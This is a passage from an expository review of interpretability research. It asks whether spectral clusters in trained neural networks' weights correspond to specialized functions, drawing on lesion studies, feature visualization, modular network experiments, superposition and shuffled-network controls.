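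Single lesions cannot show how subclusters depend on each other, so the group also lesioned them in pairs. This measures conditional importance, which is whether losing subcluster A still matters once subcluster B is gone. Suppose a network gets 90 percent of its test images right, 80 percent without A and 75 percent without B. If it gets 65 percent without both, the two losses add up, which suggests that A and B contribute separately. If it still gets 75 percent, losing A makes no difference once B is gone. In that case, A's contribution probably reaches the output through B if B is in a later layer, and A probably relies on B's output if B is in an earlier one. Drawing an arrow from the earlier subcluster to the later one in each such case gives a dependency graph, a rough diagram of how information moves through the network.

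This reasoning can fail when losing B alone brings accuracy down to the level of guessing, because losing A can then hardly lower it further, whether or not the two are connected. Single lesions can also mislead, because two subclusters that can stand in for each other will both look unimportant until someone removes them together. The preprint called its analyses exploratory, and results from one network cannot show how common important subclusters are.

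### Importance and coherence

A larger study needed a test that works without a person inspecting every cluster. People had already found specialized groups of neurons by hand. Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), gives the example of a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Finding such groups this way takes a long time, and modern networks are far too large for anyone to examine neuron by neuron.

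Hod and colleagues, who published their study in 2021 and revised it in 2022, began by imagining a perfectly modular network. It would meet three conditions:

- Every subtask is necessary for good performance on the whole task.
- Only one group of neurons carries out each subtask.
- Each group carries out only one subtask.

Removing a group from this network would lower accuracy, because the group's subtask is necessary and no other group can do it. This drop in accuracy is the basis for the first measurable property, importance. Importance requires both of the first two conditions, since removing a group does no harm if its subtask is unnecessary or if another group can also do it.

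The second property, coherence, follows from the third condition. Researchers often think of neurons as detectors of features, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur. If a group has only one subtask, its neurons should respond strongly to images that contain the features relevant to that subtask.

A group can be important or coherent for reasons other than specialization, so Hod and colleagues treat both properties as proxies for it. They recommend using their method to screen a network for groups that deserve a closer look, but it cannot identify a group's subtask.

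### The groups they tested

Hod and colleagues trained five networks of each of three designs, without pruning. The two smaller designs were perceptrons of the size that Filan and colleagues had used and convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels, both trained on MNIST. The third was a VGG design with 13 convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout and an L2 penalty on the weights. Hod and colleagues also downloaded three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

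They divided the ImageNet networks into 32 clusters and the others into 16, using both the weight graph and a graph connecting neurons whose activity was correlated across a set of images. The edge weights in the second graph were squared Spearman correlations. A Spearman correlation measures how similar two neurons' rankings of the images are when each ranking is by strength of response. Using ranks allows for nonlinear relationships. They measured activity before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, because they assumed that how negative a value is also carries information. For a convolutional channel, they first summed the absolute values across the image.

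A correlation graph has many more edges than a weight graph, because it can connect any two neurons, including neurons in the same layer. Building it also requires running the network on data. Like the weight graph, it doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships, because the correlations are squared.

For each kind of graph, the group clustered the network in two ways. Network-wide clustering used the whole graph and could produce clusters that spanned many layers. Layer-wise clustering took one layer at a time, together with its immediate neighbors. The group kept the number of clusters in each layer the same in both cases so that the results would be comparable.

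The researchers then split any cluster that spanned several layers into subclusters, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They left out subclusters consisting of a single neuron or an entire layer. For each remaining subcluster, they drew 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer and took the same measurements on them.

### Four measures

The measure of importance is the drop in accuracy on test images when the group lesions subcluster c:

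accuracy drop(c) = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy without c.

The other three measures concern coherence. One uses the same lesions but looks at each class separately. If Δ_i(c) is the drop in accuracy on images of class i, then

class range(c) = largest Δ_i(c) − smallest Δ_i(c).

Suppose that lesioning one subcluster lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on sevens and by 1 point on every other digit, while lesioning another lowers it by 3.9 points on every digit. With equal numbers of each digit, both lesions lower overall accuracy by 3.9 points, so the two subclusters are equally important by that measure. But the class range is 29 points (30 minus 1) for the first and 0 for the second. A large range suggests that a subcluster matters mainly for certain classes.

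The remaining measures use feature visualization. Starting from an arbitrary image, an optimization procedure adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the total activity of the neurons in the subcluster. If a_n(x) is the activity of neuron n on image x before the ReLU, the visualization score is approximately the highest total it can reach:

visualization score(c) = maximum over x of the sum of |a_n(x)| for all neurons n in c.

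A high score suggests that the neurons in a group respond to related features, because a single image can strongly activate the whole group. The formula uses absolute values, so a strongly negative response counts as much as a strongly positive one.

For the last measure, the group gave the optimized image to the network and looked at its answer. The network assigns a probability p_i to each class, and the output entropy is

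output entropy(c) = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …).

Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class. With ten classes, its maximum is about 2.3, when all are equally likely. Low entropy suggests that the features that activate the subcluster belong to a particular class. Class range and output entropy therefore test for coherence with respect to class labels, while the visualization score tests for coherence with respect to input features, whatever their class.

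### From ranks to a Fisher statistic

Raw values of these measures are hard to compare between layers or between subclusters of different sizes, so Hod and colleagues ranked each subcluster against its 19 random groups. The 20 possible positions have percentile ranks of 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. A low rank always means more importance or more coherence. For example, a subcluster that causes a larger accuracy drop than all 19 random groups gets 0.025.

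The Fisher statistic combines the ranks p_1 to p_n of all n subclusters in a network:

Fisher statistic = −(ln p_1 + … + ln p_n)/n.

If the subclusters were no different from random groups, every position would be equally likely and the expected score would be about 0.98. A network would score −ln 0.025, or about 3.69, if every subcluster ranked ahead of all its random groups, and about 0.03 if every subcluster ranked last.

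Because of the logarithm, the best ranks affect the statistic much more than the worst. If half the subclusters ranked first and the other half last, the statistic would be about 1.86, far above chance, although the typical subcluster would be no better than a random group. A high value is therefore evidence that the clustering found unusually many important or coherent subclusters, not that most of them are. Hod and colleagues count this as a success, since the aim is to find specialized groups where they exist, but they also report a separate effect measure for the average subcluster, which is often less favorable.

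If the subclusters are no different from random groups, the Fisher statistic multiplied by 2n, where n is the number of subclusters, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a number at least as large as the one observed. The same Fisher statistic is stronger evidence when it comes from more subclusters. A value of 1.3 gives a p-value of about 0.02 with 50 subclusters and about 0.003 with 100.

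For designs with five trained networks, the group averaged the five p-values and calculated how often chance alone would produce an average that low. Individually modest results can combine into strong evidence this way. For example, five independent p-values would average 0.1 or less by chance only about 3 times in 10,000.

There were 80 tests, so some would look significant by luck. Hod and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 percent, which gave a p-value threshold of 0.025. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent, which is not quite true here because many of them use the same networks.

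### Which subclusters were important

Of the 80 tests, 40 were significant, and 34 of those concerned either the accuracy drop or the visualization score. The table gives the Fisher statistics for network-wide clustering of the weight graph, the method closest to the one used in the clusterability experiments. An asterisk marks a significant result, and a dash marks a test the study did not report.

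| Network | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13* | 0.91 | 1.32* | 0.92 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29* | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50* | 2.12* | 1.46* | 0.99 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54* | 0.49 | 1.72* | 1.19 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91* | 1.03 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42* | 1.13 | – | – |

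The accuracy drops were significant in all five designs tested. If some subclusters caused larger drops than all 19 of their random groups and the rest behaved just like random groups, the perceptrons' statistic of 2.13 would mean that about 42 percent of subclusters were in the first category. The share would be about 58 percent for VGG-16, whose statistic was 2.54, about 16 percent for ResNet-18, and about 11 percent for the small convolutional networks. Other mixtures of ranks could produce the same statistics, including mixtures with many subclusters near the bottom.

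Important subclusters therefore appear in every design, but in very different numbers. Networks that divide more cleanly do not obviously have more of them. In the experiments of Filan and colleagues, ResNet-18 had a larger gap than VGG-16 between its n-cut and that of its shuffled copies, yet its statistic for accuracy drops is much lower. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, especially as the two studies used different numbers of clusters.

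Using 16 clusters rather than 8 or 12 made little difference on CIFAR-10. With network-wide clustering of the weights, the statistic for accuracy drops was 1.85 with 8 clusters, 1.63 with 12 and 1.50 with 16. The corresponding visualization scores were 1.87, 1.59 and 1.46.

### Coherent in features but not in classes

Coherence depended on the measure. Visualization scores were significant in 15 of the 20 combinations of network design and clustering method. Four of the five nonsignificant results came from the small convolutional networks, whose statistics were all between 1.02 and 1.10. In most cases, the other designs had an unusually large number of subclusters that a single image could activate more strongly than it could random groups of the same size.

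The measures based on class labels were rarely significant. Output entropy was significant in 4 of 20 combinations, but only barely, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.025. Class range was significant in only 2, both from clustering the weights of the CIFAR-10 networks. Even there, the high statistic of 2.12 came from a minority of subclusters, since the average subcluster had a much smaller class range than the random groups.

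In VGG-16, the class ranges showed the opposite pattern. The statistics for the four clustering methods were between 0.49 and 0.70, well below the 0.98 expected by chance. Lesioning a subcluster tended to do more damage than lesioning a random group, but the damage varied less between classes.

These results count against the simplest form of specialization, in which one cluster recognizes dogs and another recognizes trucks. Clusters could still specialize in features that several classes share. A group that detects wheels would help with cars, trucks and bicycles, and a group that detects edges would help with everything, so neither would need to belong to a single class. Hod and colleagues conclude that subclusters tended to perform coherent subtasks "but not in a class-specific way".

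"Subtask" overstates what they measured. In his dissertation, Filan says more literally that the neurons in a cluster are easier to activate together than those in a random group. He still concludes that networks specialize locally and that this specialization matches the clusters in their weights, but adds that "it is as yet unclear what exactly that role is". To find out, he suggests using finer automatic measures, inspecting clusters by hand, and asking language models to interpret them.

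Filan also sees the lack of class specialization as a problem for the common idea that neurons represent features people would recognize, since some of those features ought to matter more for some classes than for others. This led him to look for such features in networks trained to predict rewards in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. The distance between the character and the coin determines the reward, but he could recover that distance only roughly from the networks' activity. The networks also predicted the wrong reward when he edited images to place the coin above the character. He did not cluster these networks, so the results only indirectly support the idea that a cluster might have a real job that is hard to describe.

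### Weights against activations

One would expect clustering by activity to find functional groups more easily than clustering by weights, because it uses information about how the network responds to images. The accuracy drops do not bear this out:

| Network | Weights, network-wide | Weights, layer-wise | Activity, network-wide | Activity, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13* | 2.05* | 1.46* | 1.69* |
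| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29* | 1.10 | 1.73* | 1.46* |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50* | 1.15* | 1.40* | 1.56* |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54* | 2.15* | 1.89* | 1.66* |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42* | 1.29* | 1.30* | 1.31* |

Network-wide clustering of the weights has the highest average, 1.78, and the other three methods all average close to 1.55. Clustering by weights does better than clustering by activity in the perceptrons and VGG-16, but worse in the small convolutional networks. The choice makes little difference in ResNet-18.

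On CIFAR-10, clustering by activity does better on visualization scores than clustering by weights, with statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 compared with 1.46 and 1.00. This advantage is limited to one design, and without the CIFAR-10 networks, the four methods' averages are all between 1.51 and 1.59.

The comparison also somewhat favors clustering by activity over clustering by weights. Clustering by activity groups neurons whose responses rise and fall together, or in exact opposition. The visualization score is higher for groups whose neurons respond strongly to the same image, whether positively or negatively. Some of the coherence of these clusters therefore comes from the clustering method itself. The weight graph contains no information about any image, so coherence in its clusters is a more interesting result.

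Hod and colleagues at first reported a weak tendency for activity to give lower p-values, while Filan sees no clear difference based on the Fisher statistics. Either way, the result supports the optimistic view's central claim that the wiring alone carries some information about function. How much of this information is due to redundant neurons is a separate question.

Later work gives less support to the idea that the groups are separate. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues considered clustering by weights and by gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. They found that spectral clustering divides already trained models into "highly enmeshed" clusters. This is consistent with the Fisher statistics, since a subcluster can matter more than a random group and still exchange information with many others.

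### Clusters that respond to half an image

The statistics show that some subclusters are unusual, but not what they do. For one task, Hod and colleagues could say more, because they knew in advance how a network might divide it. The input was two different MNIST digits side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum.

To see whether the clusters follow the two halves of the image, the group clustered the neurons and made a picture of each subcluster in the first hidden layer. For each neuron, they calculated the correlation between its activity and the brightness of each pixel across the test images. These correlations, arranged in the shape of the image, show which parts of it the neuron responds to.

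Averaging the pictures of all the neurons in a subcluster would hide some of the structure, because two neurons might respond to the same pixels in opposite ways and their pictures would cancel out. The researchers therefore went through the neurons repeatedly before averaging, reversing the sign of any picture that was on balance opposite to the others.

Almost all the resulting pictures were biased toward the left or right half of the image. The pattern appeared with all four clustering methods, including those that used only the weights, and was stronger than in random groups of the same size. This is the study's clearest example of clusters with an identifiable job, although the comparison with random groups was made by eye and the task was especially favorable.

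The separation cannot last through the whole network, because the answer depends on both digits. Hod and colleagues describe one way that a perceptron could compute it. In their example, an earlier layer has ten neurons for the left digit and ten for the right, and in each set only the neuron for the correct digit is active, with a value of 1. The next layer has 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. Each has a bias of −1 and is connected to the neurons for its two digits with weights of 1. If both digits are present, its sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is present, the sum is 0, and if neither is present, it is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Only the neuron for the correct pair is therefore active, and a single connection from it can activate the correct answer.

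The trained perceptrons had enough neurons in each layer for this solution, though they may have found a different one. In this solution, each of the 100 neurons takes half its input from the left and half from the right, so no group of them could take input from only one side of the image. A division into left and right would be most likely to appear in the first layer, which the researchers examined.

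## The view that wiring says little about function

On the skeptical view, a trained network can have real clusters in its weights without each cluster having a distinct function. Strong connections within a cluster show that its neurons can pass a lot of signal to each other, but not how many tasks the cluster works on or whether other clusters work on the same ones.

A network's wiring can divide cleanly into clusters without each cluster handling a different task. For example, a network could have two halves that share no connections before the output, with one half receiving the left side of a photograph and the other receiving the right. If the network had to classify whether the photograph shows an animal and whether it was taken indoors, both halves would extract evidence on both questions, and the output would add it up.

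The reverse can happen too. Suppose a network has to copy its input x₁ to the output y₁ and its input x₂ to the output y₂, using two hidden neurons without a ReLU:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2

The two jobs don't interfere, since y₁ equals x₁ whatever x₂ is. But all the connections in a layer have the same absolute weight, so the weight graph gives no reason to assign either hidden neuron to one job rather than the other. Removing h₁ leaves y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 and y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/2, so neither output copies its input any more.

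In larger networks, whether clusters have distinct functions depends largely on the routes that signals take. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that structural modules become functional ones only if those routes respect the modules' boundaries. The trained perceptrons described earlier do badly by this standard. With 12 clusters and an n-cut of 9, about a quarter of the edge weight lies within clusters, and a signal crosses five layers of connections between the input pixels and the output. If a signal followed edges in proportion to their weight, and each step were independent of the last, it would stay in one cluster throughout about one time in a thousand. Real signals don't move at random, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that nearly every computation in such a network involves several clusters.

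### An experiment with two modules

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the link between structure and function directly. They built two modules into a network before training, rather than searching a trained network for clusters, and then measured whether the modules had learned to do different things.

Each module has 25 neurons, all connected to each other, and receives its own handwritten digit. The modules are recurrent, so they process the digits over several time steps and can exchange signals between steps. The network has to output the first digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. For a 0 and a 3, the correct output is 3.

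This task seems ideal for specialization, because each module could recognize its own digit and send the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman controlled the separation by changing p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections that exist in each direction between the modules. They measured structural modularity with Q, the score that Clune and colleagues used for their evolved networks. For this design, it works out to

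Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear.

| p | Connections each way | Share of a module's connections that lead out | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | about 156 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 0.11 | about 69 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.498 |

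They measured specialization in three ways after training:

- **Probing.** They froze the network and trained a separate classifier to name one of the digits from the state of one module. A specialized module should reveal its own digit and little about the other.
- **Ablation.** They trained a readout to name both digits from both modules, then switched off one module to see which digit the readout could no longer name.
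- **Correlation.** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar a module's states remained.

For each measure, they rescaled the score so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialization F is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialization is |F₁ − F₂|/2. Suppose the probe of the first module identifies the first digit correctly 91 percent of the time and the second digit 28 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and F₁ is 0.7. If the second module has the reverse scores, 0.2 for the first digit and 0.9 for the second, F₂ is −0.7 and the network's specialization is 0.7. If both modules have equal scores for both digits, the network's specialization is 0.

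Even with Q above 0.4, the networks were only weakly specialized, and all three measures rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that two of their three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means that fewer than 1 percent of the possible connections between the modules existed. The third measure, based on which weights the network needed to name each digit, rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4.

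These modules are far more separate than the clusters in ordinary trained networks. At a Q of 0.4, only a tenth of a module's connections lead out of it, compared with three quarters of the edge weight for a typical cluster in a pruned perceptron. If modules this separate specialize only weakly on a task designed to encourage specialization, a low n-cut by itself is poor evidence that a cluster is specialized.

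The comparison is imperfect, however, because Béna and Goodman fixed the boundary before training, so the network had to fit its computation around it. In the clustering studies, the boundaries formed during training and might therefore follow the computation more closely, even where they separate the clusters less sharply. Q also ignores the size of connections, whereas n-cut takes it into account. The experiment shows that separate structure doesn't guarantee separate function, but it can't show how often the two coincide when both develop during training.

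### Inputs, resources and time

Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions to see what makes modules specialize, and found that one condition is separable inputs. When they made the two digits more likely to be the same, specialization disappeared, because each digit was then a good predictor of the other. When they replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set, specialization increased.

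Specialization also increased when resources were scarce. When each module receives only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules matters most, because a module can get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules receive both digits, their size matters more. A large module can recognize both digits by itself, so the modules specialize only when they are too small to do so. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also increased specialization.

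The results also depended on how the network produced its answer. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, a single module often came to determine the answer, so it needed information about both digits. The modules therefore scored as less specialized, although determining the answer and supplying information for it could reasonably be called different functions.

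Specialization also changed between time steps. With a constant image, it fell as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, which carry new information at every step, it kept falling. When the digits appeared at random times and the other module's digit came first, a module began to specialize in that digit, then switched to its own when it appeared. A label such as "the module for the left digit" would therefore be accurate only some of the time. Labels for the left and right clusters that Hod and colleagues found in the first hidden layer are similarly limited, because later layers have to combine the two digits.

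Separable inputs may not be enough to make a network form separate groups of neurons. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks that had to hold two independent items in memory. According to the journal version, ordinary training produced neurons that responded to both items. The two groups of neurons separated only when training also penalized the information they shared. The groups' activity separated within about 300 training steps, while the weights separated more slowly. If function can change before wiring does, the weight graph may reflect function only after a delay.

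### Why modules take on other work

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) derives how linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear step, learn a family of simple tasks. The derivation shows why specialization fails in these networks.

One task involves eight objects, one for each combination of large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. The network receives an object's three features and a label unique to that object. Some of the correct outputs depend only on the features, and others are different for every object. A module that learned the first kind of output from the features alone would need few examples. Three objects chosen at random would be enough 57 percent of the time, and four 91 percent.

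But the labels also predict the features, because each label always appears with the same color. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gives weight to every input that correlates with the answer, so the network uses the labels too. If each object has one label of strength 1, the equations imply that the trained network gets eight ninths of a color-based answer from the color and one ninth from the labels. A new object has an unfamiliar label, so the ninth from the labels is missing. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an ordinary network mixes the two sources in this way for every task in the family.

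Dividing the network into modules solves the problem only if the division is perfect. A module that produces only the feature-based outputs will still use the labels if it receives them. It specializes completely only when neither its inputs nor its outputs include anything specific to individual objects.

The group found a similar effect in a convolutional network that read three-digit numbers. It had 30 outputs for naming the digits separately and 1,000 for naming the whole number. When both sets of outputs used the same layers, the network learned the separate digits only as fast as it learned the whole numbers, and it did worse on new images. When each set had its own layers, the error on the separate digits fell almost to zero, even for new images.

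This standard for specialization is strict. A module that took eight ninths of its output from the right source would fail it, though a lesion test might well show that the module is specialized. The theory suggests that pure specialization is unlikely in ordinary networks, but it is compatible with the partial specialization that Hod and colleagues measured.

ReLU networks can also learn to share neurons because sharing makes learning faster. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, studied a task in which the network had to list an object's properties, some of which depended on which of three contexts applied. The network learned as though it had four overlapping pathways, rather than a separate module for each context. Each pathway that handled contexts was active in two of the three and produced errors that other pathways learned to cancel. Adding contexts or layers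 strengthened the tendency to share neurons. The network has a definite internal structure, but removing one pathway would disrupt its performance in several contexts.

### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Even if the graph were perfectly informative, "function" would still be ambiguous. It can mean what makes a neuron active or how the neuron's activity affects the output. A neuron that responds to a loop at the top of a digit is similar to other loop detectors in the first sense, but in the second sense it is similar to any neuron that makes the network more likely to classify the digit as 8 or 9, whatever that neuron responds to.

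Lange and colleagues checked whether these two descriptions lead to the same groups. They measured the similarity of every pair of neurons within a layer of their MNIST perceptrons in four ways. The two "upstream" measures are how strongly the neurons' activity varies together across images and how similarly the neurons react to small changes in the pixels. The two "downstream" measures are how similarly the neurons affect the final layer and how much one neuron's effect on the network's error depends on the other neuron. They used a raw and a normalized version of each, for a total of eight measures.

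They clustered the neurons separately by each measure and compared the results using a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that one clustering predicts the other well. The upstream measures generally agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Since each comparison used the same layer of the same network, the disagreement can only come from how the measures define similarity.

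The researchers had expected all eight measures to give similar results. They ran the same comparison on 500 untrained networks and found that training had narrowed the gap between the families only slightly. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training, whereas much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks.

These networks had only 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and digit recognition may not divide into natural parts, so larger networks could behave differently. But the result helps explain the mixed findings on coherence. Hod and colleagues often found coherence with feature visualization, which is an upstream test, but rarely with class range, which is a downstream one. The weight graph combines each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections in a single degree, so its clusters may be a compromise between two groupings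 that don't match.

### More features than neurons

Many neurons don't belong to a single group, as any method that puts each neuron in exactly one cluster assumes they do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons. The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues studied it in very small networks. For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own pattern of activity.

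| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers A perfectly. If A and B are both present, the network reads each as only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

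No division of these two neurons gives each feature its own group. Switching off neuron 1 erases A and weakens B and C to 0.75. Switching off neuron 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable. A lesion study could show that both neurons are important and affect different features without finding the unit that represents any one of them.

Superposition is less of a problem for large clusters if the features that share neurons are related, since a cluster could represent hundreds of overlapping features of animals and still be a cluster for animals. But sharing neurons harms a network least when the features seldom occur together, and such features are often unrelated. The problem is worse in some networks than in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that some neurons are easy to interpret while others in the same layer are polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image classifier,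 polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. In language models, they are especially common in the early layers.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured how much dividing a network by neurons can miss. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for two parts with a double dissociation, meaning that removing one part damages the first task and spares the second, while removing the other does the reverse. The parts could be sets of neurons or directions in the space of the neurons' activity. For example, in the copying network above, removing the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together erases y₁ and leaves y₂ intact, although removing either neuron damages both outputs.

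In networks that used tanh, a smooth function with upper and lower limits, the score for a pair of unrelated tasks was 0.00 when the researchers assigned neurons to tasks by their activity. Searching for a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. Allowing any rotated set of directions raised it to 0.37, and allowing directions that were not at right angles raised it to 0.47. The networks kept the tasks fairly separate, but in directions that no grouping of neurons could capture.

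The same experiment also gives some support to clustering neurons. In networks that used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, dividing the neurons gave a score of 0.59, compared with 0.73 for rotated directions. The clustering studies mostly used ReLU networks, so the softplus result is probably more relevant to them. Saha and colleagues specified which two tasks their method should separate, while spectral clustering of the weight graph is done without that information.

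### Dividing parameters instead of neurons

If neurons are the wrong units to study, one can try dividing up the weights instead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists, called components, that add up to it. Training adjusts the components so that each is as simple as possible and the network needs as few of them as possible for any given input.

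A component can involve many neurons, each of which can also take part in many other components. In the copying network, the connections from x₁ to the hidden neurons and from there to y₁ form one component, and the corresponding connections for x₂ and y₂ form another, so both hidden neurons belong to both components. Braun and colleagues give the example of a stored fact, such as that the sky is blue, which might depend on neurons across several layers and still correspond to a single component.

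In tests on small networks whose correct division was already known, the method recovered the individual features of a network with superposition. It also recovered the functions of networks that computed more functions than they had neurons, including functions spread over two or more layers. Dividing neurons into disjoint groups must fail in these cases. However, the method needed too much computation for realistic networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a successor that needs less, because it uses simpler pieces and learns to predict which of them are needed for each input.

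Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model used about 205 at each position in a text. The division is still imperfect. With a long enough search, they found ways to ruin the model's output by partly removing pieces that the method had classed as unnecessary. But the results suggest that a network can have many specialized parts that overlap too much for any clustering of its neurons to separate.

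### Networks with built-in branches

The best evidence against this view comes from networks that were designed with separate parts. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) examines image classifiers in which some layers split into branches that exchange no information until they rejoin. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, has two branches in its early layers because its designers wanted to train it on two processors. One branch came to detect mainly black-and-white edges and textures, and the other mainly colors. The same split appeared when researchers retrained the network, and when they trained other designs with two early branches or used a different set of photographs.

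InceptionV1 has smaller branches in its later layers, and some of them are highly specialized. In one layer, all 30 neurons that detect curves and related shapes are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons fell into branches at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, all nine neurons that distinguish color from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.

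These branches also use larger kernels than their neighbors, which might suit them to certain features. But kernel size can't be the whole explanation, because the two branches specialize in different things despite having the same kernel size. The effect is also uneven. Voss and colleagues found only faint patterns in AlexNet's later layers and could not rule out that these were noise.

Branches have no connections between them until they rejoin, which corresponds to the top of the range of Q, where Béna and Goodman also found specialization. Size also mattered in both studies. Specialization was clearest in branches that made up a small part of their layer, and Béna and Goodman's modules with a shared input specialized when they were too small to do everything. Built-in branches show that wiring can organize function, but they are weak evidence about clusters that exchange most of their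 signal with the rest of the network. The evidence is also limited to the features that neurons detect, since Voss and colleagues did not lesion the branches to see what each contributes to the answer.

One of their results does apply to ordinary layers. They took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and used a singular value decomposition to find the main patterns of connection between their neurons. This is close to spectral clustering of a two-layer weight graph. The strongest pattern separated color detectors from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate neurons by how fine a texture they detect. The calculation used no images, yet it recovered the same division that appears in AlexNet's branches. The wiring does reveal something about function here, although early layers are a favorable case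 because they detect simple features that are easy to name.

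## Are shuffled networks a fair comparison?

Each shuffled copy of a trained network keeps the number of layers, their widths and the exact set of weights in every layer, so none of these can explain a difference in n-cut. But shuffling changes more than the clusters, and some trained networks fail the shuffle test by margins so large that they raise doubts about what the test measures.

### Networks that fail the test

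Filan and colleagues found relative clusterability in most of their perceptrons and in the ImageNet networks. Some of their other networks had higher n-cuts than their shuffled copies:

| Network | N-cut | Mean of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, unpruned | 8.19 | 3.82 |
| Perceptron with L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 |

In the small convolutional networks, 87 percent of the edge weight leaves its cluster, against 84 percent in the shuffled copies, a small difference in the wrong direction. The other two results are much stranger. In the perceptrons with an L1 penalty, for example, 84 percent leaves its cluster, but only 23 percent does when the same weights are randomly rearranged.

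The CIFAR-10 perceptrons in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also compared poorly with their shuffled copies. After pruning, five of the ten networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all their copies, and before pruning all ten were. Before pruning, their n-cuts with 4 clusters were between 2.41 and 2.45, about the same as in untrained networks, while their copies averaged about 2.25. Training had made the weights uneven enough for a random arrangement of them to be easier to divide, but it had not made the networks themselves easier to divide. Of the ten unpruned MNIST networks trained without dropout, only one had a lower n-cut than all its copies.

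Whether a network passes the test can depend on the number of clusters. With 2 clusters, none of the 40 networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST passed, but 18 of the 20 trained on CIFAR-10 did. Nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout passed with 2 clusters, while only one of the ten had passed with 4.

The sizes of the layers probably explain the 2-cluster results. Before pruning, these perceptrons have about 200,000 weights in the first layer of connections, 65,536 in each of the next three and 2,560 in the last. If the average weight is the same in every layer, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of about 0.34, however the weights are arranged. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had average n-cuts between 0.31 and 0.33, and so did their shuffled copies. With only two clusters, the algorithm was probably separating early layers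 from late ones. Shuffling leaves the layers in place, so the test had almost nothing to detect.

### How tiny groups produce low n-cuts

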